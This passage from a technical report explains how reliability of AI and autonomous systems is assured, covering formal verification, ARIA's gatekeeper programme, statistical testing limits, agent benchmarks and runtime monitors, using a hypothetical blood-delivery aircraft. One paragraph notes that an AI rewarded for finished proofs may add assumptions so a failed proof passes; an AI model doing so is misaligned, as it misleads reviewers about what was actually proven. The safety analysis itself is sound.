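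Networks trained to be easy to verify give a better idea of what is possible. One such network labelled 83.5% of test images correctly on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The contest's winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved for 66.0% of the images that the label stays correct under any change of up to 2/255 per pixel. A wider version of this network was slightly more accurate, but the tool could prove the same for only 60.3% of the images. Another network labelled 57.2% of the images correctly, and the tool proved for 35.5% that the label stays correct under changes of up to 8/255. The tool had up to 1,000 seconds per image and ran out of time on about 5% of 60,000 problems.

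A change of 2/255 in pixel values is too small to see. Detecting the porter behind the trolley is harder to specify, because nobody can write down the set of all images that contain a person. Some of the contest's problems avoid this difficulty by replacing the camera with a second network that generates images. A proof then covers every image the generator can produce, but those may not include the one that matters. In one such problem, an aircraft is taxiing, and the generator's inputs are the aircraft's position, its heading and two features of the surroundings. Another of the contest's problems concerns the stability of a small drone, and it models the physics with a neural network trained to imitate the real equations of motion.

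Verifiers can also be wrong. The contest awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one, and it includes problems with known answers to expose bugs. Many tools assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so a borderline proof may not hold for the network as it runs. Some tools also include statistical methods that establish only a probability. An engineer should therefore ask which method produced a "verified" result.

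### The guaranteed safe AI proposal

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, the 2024 paper by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, proposes using this kind of reasoning for advanced AI. For the blood aircraft, the world model would contain the landing probabilities and the equations of motion, the safety specification would contain the limits on close approaches, and programs like those above would serve as the verifier. Far larger systems are harder because no team could build the model or find the proof by hand.

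In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) made this into a programme at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. *Safeguarded AI* argues that tests of an AI model cover a limited number of prompts and give little confidence about the rest. It proposes a "gatekeeper" that lets an AI system operate only if there is a proven limit on the probability of harm. AI models would help experts write the world model and specification, and would search for the proof. A small, formally verified program would check the proof. Another component would retrain the AI system into a form that is easier to verify. The plan was to demonstrate this in at least one valuable area, such as balancing an electricity grid.

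ARIA has since cancelled the £18 million part of the programme that would have developed specialised AI models, and moved the money to tools for modelling and proof. In the interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says that general models had improved faster than he expected, so it no longer seemed worth paying a team to develop specialised ones. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 version of the thesis, adds that international agreement on using gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme's initial application is now cybersecurity.

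According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the £59 million programme is accepting proposals from teams that will use AI to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. A separate team will then attack the software. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists awards of £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team. Work on physical systems also continues, and ARIA's *Funded projects* lists a project on supermartingale certificates as still active. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

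ARIA says it chose cybersecurity because it is urgent and gives quick feedback. Software is also where a world model is easiest to get right, because a program is already precisely defined. A model of a firewall needs to include the program, the processor and the messages that may arrive, and it can allow for any possible message. A model of an electricity grid must also account for weather, ageing equipment and customers.

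### Whether the world can be modelled well enough

Critics doubt that anyone can write a model of the physical and social world accurate enough to support a guarantee. Steunebrink's objection to describing open environments, discussed earlier, applies even more strongly here, because a gatekeeper for a powerful AI system would need to cover every important way in which the system could cause harm. People are especially hard to model because they change their behaviour in response to the system, like the drivers who learn to cut in front of self-driving cars. If an AI system gives advice, the harm depends on what people do with it, and there are no equations for that. A model detailed enough to include such behaviour might also be too large for humans to check, even though the guarantee would depend on it.

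A model can be safe to rely on without being accurate, as long as it allows for everything that can happen. The barrier calculation assumes only a limit on how fast people move, and does not predict where they will walk. Sprinters can exceed a limit of 8 m/s, but the engineers can raise it to 13 m/s, which is faster than anyone has run. An aircraft flying at 12 m/s would then have to start braking about 108 m away instead of 80 m, and be able to back away at 13 m/s. Robust models similarly assume only limits on unknown probabilities. Dalrymple also proposes to model only the parts of the world that matter for a given task, and to have AI help experts build models that they could not build alone. Ammann adds monitoring during operation to detect when observations no longer fit the model.

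This reply is convincing where physics limits what can happen, as it does for speed, weight and battery charge. It is much weaker for social effects. A model that allows people to respond in any way is broad enough, but its bound will usually be useless, like the landing bound of 0 when the range has to include fog. Ammann similarly concedes that in fields such as epidemiology and climate, the programme may have to aim for models that are consistent instead of correct. The approach therefore looks promising for an aircraft on two surveyed routes or for a firewall, but the critics have the stronger argument so far about AI systems that act in the world mainly by talking to people.

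### What AI-written proofs change

The effort that proof required used to settle many of these questions in practice. A US defence research programme, HACMS, showed that formally verified software could resist sustained attack by experts, even aboard a crewed helicopter. But as Ammann notes, the effort of proof has grown steeply with the size of the system. In 2026 AI can do much of that work. The proof may be very long and the AI that wrote it may be unreliable, but neither matters much if a small, trusted program checks every step.

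AI can also write the software that does the verifying. A team used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for two months to build Vibecheck, which came second in the neural-network contest. This suggests that such tools have become much easier to build. However, a bug in Vibecheck could make it declare a false property true. To avoid relying on its code, a user would need a certificate that a simpler program can check.

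Proofs that take less work help most when engineers would otherwise do without them. Engineers can then prove a property again after each software update, or repeat the landing calculation for dozens of assumptions about gusts and fog. They can also compare designs more easily, since a proof that fails for one may succeed for another.

Automating proofs does not make the assumptions easier to check. An AI system could produce a correct, machine-checked proof that the aircraft lands with probability 0.999 in a model without fog, and the real rate would still be about 0.949. Making proofs easier to produce may even make this mistake more common, because the easiest way to make a failed proof succeed is often to add an assumption, and an AI system rewarded for finished proofs has an incentive to do so. Ammann expects trust to depend mainly on the specifications and assumptions, and wants tools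 that help people examine them. Ammann also points out that the recipient of a proof needs reason to believe that it applies to the system actually in use.

The hospital's reviewers should therefore spend most of their time on the list of assumptions and little on the proof. They need to know who measured each assumption, where and when, because a proof can't establish facts such as the number of foggy days at the landing pad.

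## Estimating reliability from tests and operation

The landing calculation gave a success rate of 0.999 when it left out fog and about 0.949 when it included fog. Flying the aircraft would help show which figure is closer to the true rate, because real flights encounter fog even if the calculation omits it. But a record of flights without failures supports only a modest claim about reliability, and only for similar flights.

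Any count of failures also needs a measure of exposure, such as miles driven or hours worked. Ten close approaches would be a good record for an aircraft that had flown ten million hours but a terrible one after a hundred. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, note that reports of AI incidents rarely include exposure, so readers usually can't turn the counts into rates.

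### What a run of clean flights supports

Suppose each flight fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n flights in a row all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. To get a bound with 95% confidence, the engineer finds the value of p at which a clean run this long would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up from 2.996. After 3,000 clean flights, the engineer can claim a failure probability below about one in a thousand. Tan's figure of 299 clean cases for a 1% limit comes from the same formula.

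The table applies it to the blood aircraft, assuming 20 half-hour flights a day:

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Failure-free operation needed | Time for one aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| At least 99% of flights arrive on time | 299 flights | 15 days |
| The battery rule is false on at most 1 flight in 10,000 | About 30,000 flights | 4 years |
| At most 2 close approaches per million flight hours | About 1.5 million hours | 410 years |
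| At most 1 failure per billion flight hours | About 3 billion hours | 820,000 years |

A larger fleet would finish the test sooner but would still have to fly the same number of hours in total. With 1,000 aircraft, the hospital could test the close-approach limit in five months, but by then it would have exposed the public to 1.5 million hours of flight by unproven aircraft.

A failure during the test doesn't rule out the claim, but it makes the test longer. For the 99% delivery target, one late flight raises the requirement from 299 flights to 473, and two raise it to 628. Engineers should plan for a longer test, because an aircraft that is late on only 0.5% of flights, half the permitted rate, has a 22% chance of completing 299 flights without a late one. They should also fix the rules in advance, because a team that restarts the count after every late flight will eventually get 299 in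 a row even if 2% of flights are late, after about 21,000 flights on average.

The formula also assumes that flights are independent, which the weather makes doubtful. Suppose the aircraft completes 3,000 flights over 150 days. If fog makes every flight on a foggy day fail, the number of independent trials is closer to 150 than 3,000, and the bound on the proportion of bad days is 3/150, or 2%. If all 150 days were in summer, the record provides very little evidence about reliability in November.

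### Why testing cannot reach one failure in a billion hours

Two papers from 1993 set out the limits of this method for safety-critical software. Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, considered someone who begins with no opinion about a system's failure rate and treats all rates as equally likely. After t₀ hours without a failure, that person should put the chance of another t failure-free hours at

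t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A system that has run for a thousand hours without failure therefore has only an even chance of running a thousand more without failure. An even chance of surviving a billion hours requires a billion failure-free hours of evidence, or about 114,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini also considered other evidence, including the quality of the development process and the record of similar products, and concluded that it could not make up for a shortfall this large.

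Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that redundancy does not get around the problem, because nobody can establish that the redundant programs fail independently. If three separately written programs each fail once in 1,000 demands, a rate that is practical to test for, and their failures are independent, all three fail together once in a billion demands. But if just 1% of each program's failures come from a mistake that all three share, they fail together at least once in 100,000 demands, which is 10,000 times as often. Showing that shared failures are rare enough would take as much testing as showing directly that the whole system is reliable enough. In Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), 27 programs written separately from one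 specification failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict.

Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the clean-run formula to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, a study for the research organisation RAND. American traffic killed about 1.09 people per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that they do no worse, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. If the cars' true death rate is 20% lower than that of human drivers, a test with a good chance of detecting the difference needs about 11 billion miles.

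### Prior evidence

Defenders of more ambitious claims reply that people always know something about a system before they test it. The engineers of the blood aircraft have a proof about its controller and years of experience with its motors, and Bayesian inference lets them combine this evidence with the flight results. The usual difficulty is choosing the prior, which assigns probabilities to all possible failure rates before the test, because a slightly optimistic prior can produce a very optimistic estimate.

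Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, ask for less. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a belief that the evidence supports, then assumes the worst about everything else. Suppose the engineers are 90% sure that the software will in effect never fail. The worst assumption about the other 10% is that the failure rate is just above the limit b, where it is most likely to escape notice. After n clean flights, the probability that the rate is within the limit is at least

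0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × (1 − b)ⁿ).

For a limit of one in 1,000, this reaches 95% confidence after 747 flights, compared with about 3,000 without the prior belief. If the engineers are only 50% sure, they need 2,943 flights, almost as many as without the belief. If they are 95% sure, they need no flights, so much of the conclusion can come from the prior.

The prior belief reduces the testing needed, but not enough to make the strictest targets practical. For a target of one failure per billion hours, a 90% prior belief still requires 747 million failure-free flight hours. The belief also needs its own justification, which is much easier to provide for a small, formally verified program than for a neural network. It cannot apply to the whole aircraft, because motors and batteries fail.

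### Rare-event simulation

In importance sampling, engineers simulate rare conditions more often than they occur, then reduce the weight of each result to correct for this. Suppose a violent downdraught affects one flight in 100,000. The engineers simulate 1,000 flights that all meet one, and 20 of them pass too close to someone. The estimated rate of close passes due to downdraughts is 0.02 × 10⁻⁵ = 2 × 10⁻⁷ per flight, within the limit of one per million flights. Ordinary simulation would need about five million flights to produce one such event.

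A related method, splitting, divides a rare event into stages. Suppose one simulated flight in 100 comes within 100 m of a person. The program saves the state of the simulation at each of those moments and restarts many copies from it. If one in 100 of those copies comes within 60 m, and one in 100 of the copies restarted from there comes within 30 m, the probability that a flight comes within 30 m is one in a million. A few thousand runs at each stage are enough for a rough estimate.

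In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained simulated drivers to create dangerous situations for a self-driving car. They reported evaluations 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary driving tests, enough to reduce centuries of testing to months or days.

These methods make up for the shortage of flights, but their estimates depend on the simulator's assumptions. If downdraughts at the hospital's rooftop are ten times as common as the engineers assumed, the corrected estimate is 2 × 10⁻⁶, which exceeds the aircraft's limit. The estimate also leaves out failures that the simulator cannot produce. A simulator with perfect lidar would never have produced the two Amazon drone crashes, however many flights it ran. Simulation is therefore best for measuring how often known dangers cause harm. Engineers still need real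 flights to check its assumptions and to reveal dangers that nobody listed.

### What zero errors meant for AERA

AERA, the best-effort architecture from the start of the report, shows how a perfect record can be weak evidence. Nivel and colleagues built a prototype that learned to hold a conversation by watching two people interact through avatars in a virtual room. In the first experiment, an interviewer asked an interviewee to move cubes and spheres around a table. In the second, the two discussed how to recycle objects such as bottles and cans, using a vocabulary of 100 words. The prototype then took the place of either the interviewer or the interviewee.

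| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Material it learned from | About 2.5 minutes, 17 turns | About 20 hours, 8,000 turns |
| Test afterwards | A few minutes in each role | Tens of minutes in each role |
| Errors found in the test | 0 | 0 |

The prototype only monitored the 8,000 turns, so they don't justify claiming an error rate below 0.04% per turn (3 divided by 8,000). It made no errors in the second test, which was far shorter. If that test lasted 30 minutes in each role, at the same 400 turns an hour, it contained about 400 turns, and the upper bound on the error rate is 3/400, or 0.75% per turn.

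Even that estimate is generous, because turns within one conversation are hardly independent. If an interview lasts three minutes, the hour held 20 interviews, and 20 interviews without an error support only the claim that fewer than 14% contain one. The tests also sampled only one of the people the prototype might meet, and that person was one of the two developers it had watched.

Nivel and colleagues conclude that the prototype had acquired "very reliable models", and expect its skills to carry over to other people because the developers were not actors and did not follow a script. The experiments support the claim that the prototype learned. It picked up sentence structure without being given a grammar, and when an interviewee deliberately talked for too long, it interrupted to keep to the time limit, although it had never seen that happen so early in an interview. But the experiments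 give little evidence that it would be reliable in service. Showing that would require many interviews with strangers, held after learning had stopped and assessed using a written definition of an error.

### How consistently AI agents succeed

Modern AI agents, which use language models to carry out tasks with software tools, have much longer test records. Most of these report average success, and an average hides a difference that matters to anyone relying on the agent. Suppose two agents each succeed on 90% of attempts. The first has a 90% chance on every task. The second always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails on the tenth. If each agent tries every task five times:

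| | Average success | Share of tasks with at least one success | Share of tasks with five successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% chance on every task | 90% | 99.999% | 59% |
| Always succeeds on 90% of tasks | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Researchers call the middle measure pass@k and the last one pass^k, where k is the number of attempts. Pass@k suits work where someone can check the results and keep the best, such as looking for a proof, while pass^k suits work where every attempt must succeed, such as issuing refunds. The second agent is usually easier to use safely, because its owner can learn which tasks not to give it.

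In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured this, among other things, for 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used two benchmarks: GAIA, with 165 tasks involving web browsing and file handling, and τ-bench, a customer-service simulation. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the remaining 26. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions, changed data formats, and deliberately made tools fail.

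Their twelve metrics fall into four groups. Consistency covers whether repeated runs have the same outcome, take similar steps and use similar resources. Robustness covers the effects of rewording, changed formats and faults. Predictability covers whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results, and safety covers how often it breaks rules and how much harm that does. They score the consistency of outcomes on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. Five successes out of five score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, because the researchers wanted to measure consistency separately from ability. A customer therefore needs to see the success rate as well.

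Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability rose only slightly, while accuracy rose much more. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. All the models had low outcome consistency, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents handled tool failures well, but some did noticeably worse when an instruction was reworded. Newer models' confidence was a better guide to their average success rate, but on GAIA it did not become better at separating successes from failures, which an owner needs to do when deciding which results to check. The newest models broke fewer rules. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

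These results cover two benchmarks, with one agent setup for each, and stronger models have appeared since. The 26 customer-service tasks gave 130 runs per model. By the clean-run formula, even 130 successes would show only that the failure rate is below about 2.3%, and that bound assumes independent runs, which repeated runs of the same task are not. The study is therefore good evidence that average accuracy is a poor guide to consistency, but it could not have shown that any agent meets aircraft reliability standards.

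### Longer tasks at 50% and 80% success

In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, explains how it measures the way an AI agent's success rate changes with task length. It estimates how long each software task takes a skilled person, runs the agent on the task six times, and fits a curve for the probability of success against human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it gives an 80% chance. Both measure a task's difficulty, not how long the AI works on it.

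Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 50% horizon doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025, then more than doubled between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months apart.

The 80% horizon is far shorter than the 50% horizon. According to METR figures quoted in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, were 14 hours 30 minutes at 50% and 1 hour 3 minutes at 80%. If both horizons double twice a year, a model that can do 14-hour tasks at 80% success will come almost two years after one that can do them at 50%.

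An AI system still fails a fifth of tasks at its 80% horizon, and METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Estimating one would require many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken tasks could change the result. Extending the curve through GPT-5's two figures would put its 99% horizon at about half a minute, but this only roughly illustrates the scale because the curve's shape is uncertain at such high success rates. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take a person 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as those that take 30 minutes, so a small change in success rate within that range changes the horizon a lot.

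The estimates for long tasks are also imprecise. In May 2026, METR added a warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities were getting harder to measure. Cotra gives Opus 4.6 a corrected 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The speed of improvement is more certain than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation of the analysis, but that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

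In METR's tests, GPT-5 made repeated attempts at tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it were given six attempts at each task and succeeded half the time on the mixed ones, it would complete about 34% of all these tasks on every attempt. If it had an even chance on every task, that figure would be less than 2%. Real agents seem to fall between the two invented agents above.

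Work outside a benchmark is harder for agents. METR's tasks are self-contained and a program can check the answers, and METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tests six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of employees. A hospital that wants an agent to schedule its blood flights should therefore measure success on its own scheduling requests, including the unclear ones.

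### A hundred steps in a row

A high success rate on short tasks can still mean failure on a long one. If a task has 100 steps, each succeeds with probability 0.99, and the failures are independent, the whole task succeeds with probability

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

To finish 99% of 100-step tasks, an agent needs a success rate of about 99.99% per step. Catching mistakes is often easier than avoiding them. If an agent makes errors on 1% of steps but notices and repairs nine in ten of them, its effective failure rate falls to 0.1% per step and it finishes about 90% of the tasks.

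The figure of 37% is too low if errors cluster. Suppose the agent misunderstands one task in 100 and gets every step of it wrong, but makes no mistakes elsewhere. It still succeeds on 99% of steps, but it now completes 99% of tasks. For backups, clustering makes the calculated reliability too high, because a second agent that checks the first helps only if it does not make the same mistake. Pan and colleagues describe experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together, so multiplying their failure rates made the system look safer than it was.

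### What driverless-car records show

Driverless taxis have now driven enough miles to be compared directly with human drivers, at least for common crashes. The peer-reviewed study *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks at 56.7 million miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covers all the miles that Waymo's cars drove with no one behind the wheel through January 2025. It compares their crash rates with those of human drivers in similar vehicles on similar roads in the same areas.

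Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than human drivers did, with a 95% interval from 87% to 99%. They also had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and about 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries. None of the 11 crash types was significantly more frequent for Waymo's cars.

The researchers work for Waymo, but this is less of a concern because the crash reports come from a public federal database. Human crash rates depend largely on police reports, which miss many minor crashes, so the researchers have to estimate how many. The human average also includes drunk drivers and old cars, so an autonomous car could beat it and still crash more often than a sober, attentive driver in a new car. But these problems can't easily explain a reduction of 80% or 90%. For injury crashes on the roads where Waymo operated, this is strong evidence,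 and much better than anything available for AI agents.

Deaths are still too rare to give a reliable death rate. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause about 0.6 deaths in 56.7 million miles, so an average human driver would have a better than even chance of driving that far without one. By Waymo's own count, its cars had driven 127 million miles by September 2025, less than half of the 275 million miles without a death that RAND calculated would be needed. A single death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. The result also depends on which deaths are counted. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a group of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo car, and killed a person. The Waymo car could hardly have prevented that, but the national death rate includes such crashes, so a fair comparison has to include them.

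Miles are also less independent for a fleet than for human drivers, because every car runs nearly the same software. When a power cut disabled San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, many Waymo cars stopped in the streets at about the same time. A fault that appears only in rare, city-wide conditions could go undetected through a hundred million ordinary miles and then affect hundreds of cars in an hour. For such faults, the number of power cuts, floods and earthquakes the fleet has experienced matters more than the number of miles, and it has experienced few so far.

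## Adding a verified monitor and backup controller

Engineers are unlikely to show, by proof or testing alone, that a complex flight controller stays within two close approaches per million flight hours. The controller may be too complicated to prove correct, and the test flights would take centuries. With runtime assurance, engineers avoid much of this difficulty by adding a small monitor and a simple backup controller that takes over before the aircraft crosses a limit. The complex controller still flies the aircraft the rest of the time, but only the added parts need a proof.

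Fighter jets already carry a system of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how it recovered an F-16 over Arizona in May 2016, after a student pilot passed out while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet dived from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds while the instructor shouted over the radio. Auto GCAS then rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

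The untrusted controller here was a human, but the method is the same for a neural network. One rescue doesn't show how often the system works, but Hobbs and colleagues give its reliability as 98%. If that means it fails 2% of the times a pilot needs it, it falls within SIL 1, the lowest of the IEC's levels.

### The Simplex architecture

Auto GCAS is an example of the Simplex architecture, which has a primary controller that does not have to be trusted, a backup controller, a switch between them, and a monitor. The monitor has to act early, because a vehicle can still be within its limits when it is too late to avoid a crash. For example, a car heading toward a wall two feet away at 100 miles per hour has not crashed, but it cannot stop in time.

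Engineers therefore distinguish allowed states, which satisfy every limit now, from recoverable states. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines the recoverable states as a set R of allowed states such that the backup controller, starting anywhere in R, keeps the system in R from then on. At every time step, the monitor predicts the next state x′ that the primary controller's command would produce:

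- if x′ is in R, the switch passes the command on
- otherwise, the switch uses the backup controller's command

If the aircraft starts in R, it stays in R. A command that passes the check leads to a state in R by definition, and so does the backup controller's command. Since this is true at every step, the aircraft never breaks a limit.

The argument assumes nothing about the primary controller, so the engineers can retrain or replace it without repeating the proof. But they have to know how the aircraft responds to commands, and the backup controller has to work. A very poor primary controller would also hand over to the backup on every flight. Hobbs and colleagues warn that runtime assurance should add to confidence in the primary controller, not replace that confidence.

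### When the blood aircraft has to switch

Suppose the blood aircraft is flying at 15 metres per second towards a crane, and its backup controller simply brakes to a hover. The earlier clearance calculation assumed braking of 4 m/s² and would fail if a gust weakened it, so the engineers now count on only 3 m/s². They also allow 0.5 seconds between the decision to switch and the start of braking. With speed v, delay τ and braking a, the distance needed to stop is

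vτ + v²/(2a) = 15 × 0.5 + 15²/(2 × 3) = 7.5 + 37.5 = 45 m.

The position reading may be wrong by 2 m. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the aircraft can also travel 1.5 m between checks. The backup controller must therefore take over when the measured distance falls to 48.5 m.

People need more room than cranes because they move and because the aircraft has to stay 30 m away from them:

| What is ahead | Calculation | Distance at which the backup takes over |
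|---|---|---|
| A crane | 45 + 2 + 1.5 | 48.5 m |
| A person standing still | 30 + 45 + 2 + 1.5 | 78.5 m |
| A person running towards the aircraft at 8 m/s | 30 + 23 × 0.5 + 23²/6 + 2 + 2.3 | About 134 m |

The last row follows the earlier clearance calculation, with the gap closing at 23 m/s. A person who is standing still may start moving, so the monitor has to use the last row for everyone.

A speed error of 1 m/s is enough to use up the 3.5 m margin. If the aircraft is flying at 16 m/s when its instruments show 15, it needs almost 51 m to stop. The calculation also assumes that the primary controller does not accelerate the aircraft during the half-second delay. If it accelerates at 3 m/s² until the brakes take effect, the stopping distance grows to about 53 m. The engineers could add the extra distance to the margin, or have the autopilot enforce a speed limit of 15 m/s.

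One formula can describe the recoverable states of a crane but not those of an F-16 over mountains, so Auto GCAS repeatedly simulates its recovery manoeuvre and checks the predicted path against a terrain map. This is easier than working out all recoverable states in advance, but the prediction becomes less accurate the longer the manoeuvre takes.

Simulation also allows the use of a backup controller that nobody has proved safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that proof with runtime checks. In the general approach, as Hobbs and colleagues explain it, the backup controller computes an escape route at each step and a monitor checks it. If a new route fails the check, the vehicle follows the last one that passed to a safe state. Mehmood and colleagues used this approach to prevent collisions in simulated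 groups of F-16s whose neural-network controllers sometimes gave unsafe commands.

If a backup controller can recover from only a few states, the primary controller must stay within those states. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, address this by giving a mobile robot several backup controllers and computing the safe region for the current context as the robot drives. For the blood aircraft, a second backup that climbs over a crane instead of stopping might allow the monitor to switch later.

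### Shields for rules with several steps

Some requirements, unlike stopping distance, depend on a sequence of decisions. Engineers can enforce these with a shield, a computed component that blocks any action that would make the requirement impossible to guarantee. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) developed shields for systems that learn by trial and error, which might otherwise try dangerous actions.

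The engineers write the requirement in temporal logic and build a simplified model of the surroundings. A program then solves a game against a hostile environment, like the games described earlier, except that the system now has to avoid bad states for ever instead of reaching a good one. The program starts with W₀, the set of states that do not yet violate the requirement, and repeatedly removes states from which the environment could force a violation:

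Wᵢ₊₁ = all s in Wᵢ for which ∃ action a, ∀ response r: next(s, a, r) ∈ Wᵢ.

When no more states can be removed, the remaining set W contains every state from which the system can keep meeting the requirement. In state s, the shield permits action a exactly when next(s, a, r) is in W for every response r.

For example, suppose the blood aircraft must never run out of charge before it reaches a landing site. Each segment of the route uses one unit of charge in calm air and two in a headwind, so W contains the states with at least two units for every segment to the nearest site. The aircraft has seven units and is three segments from the nearest site. The shield blocks flying a segment further out, because that would leave at most six units when the return might need eight. The shield permits one minute of hovering, which uses one unit and leaves the six that the return might need, but blocks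 a second minute.

A shield can either give the agent a list of permitted actions before it chooses, or replace an unsafe choice afterwards. Either way, it restricts the agent as little as possible, because it blocks only actions that could lead outside W. It identifies those actions using the model, which has to include everything the real environment can do. If a strong headwind can make the aircraft use three units per segment and the model omits this, the shield will let the aircraft go too far.

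*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a tool that computes shields for a chosen requirement and probability threshold. The shield can replace a blocked action with a fixed one, such as braking. If the threshold limits the risk of each decision separately to one in 1,000, a flight with 100 such decisions could still fail almost 10% of the time.

### Adjusting a command by the least amount

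A Simplex switch leaves the primary controller alone until it hands control to the backup, which suddenly brakes as hard as it can. If the switch returns control to the primary controller as soon as the aircraft is back in the safe region, the two controllers may alternate rapidly, which wears out motors. Auto GCAS avoids this by keeping control until the aircraft is clear of the ground. Another solution is to change the primary controller's command gradually.

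Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, do this with a control barrier function h, which is zero or more in the safe states and negative elsewhere. (The barrier certificate B used earlier has the opposite sign.) At each moment, a program solves

minimise ‖u − u₀‖² subject to dh/dt + α(h) ≥ 0,

where u₀ is the primary controller's command, u is the command that the aircraft carries out, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. At the edge of the safe region, where h = 0, the condition prevents h from falling any further. Well inside the region, h may fall, but only at a limited rate.

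For the aircraft approaching a crane d metres away, ignoring the delay, a suitable function is h = d − v²/6. If α(h) is 0.5h, the condition works out as

acceleration ≤ 3 × (0.5h/v − 1).

At 15 m/s, this gives:

| Distance to the crane | h | Permitted command |
|---|---|---|
| 97.5 m | 60 | Accelerate at up to 3 m/s² |
| 67.5 m | 30 | Hold speed or slow down |
| 52.5 m | 15 | Brake at 1.5 m/s² or more |
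| 37.5 m | 0 | Brake at 3 m/s² |

If the primary controller is already braking hard enough, the filter leaves its command unchanged. If the controller tries to hold its speed, the filter corrects it gently at first and more strongly later. The drawback is that the filter starts to intervene at 67.5 m, whereas a Simplex switch could wait until 37.5 m. Replacing 0.5 with a larger number delays the intervention and makes it more abrupt.

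In this example, the aircraft can always satisfy the condition by braking at 3 m/s², but that is not true of every function an engineer might choose. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) points out that the calculation may have no solution when safety conditions conflict with the limits of the motors, and derives tests for whether a solution exists throughout a region. Without such a test, engineers need another backup for when the calculation has no solution. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) concerns the use of these filters on a full-size aircraft, the VISTA F-16 research jet.

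### Safe and useless

All three methods guarantee safety properties, but they can't make the aircraft deliver anything, and each can prevent a delivery. An aircraft that turns back at the first sign of a person, a cloud or a crane is safe, but it is as useless for deliveries as one that never takes off.

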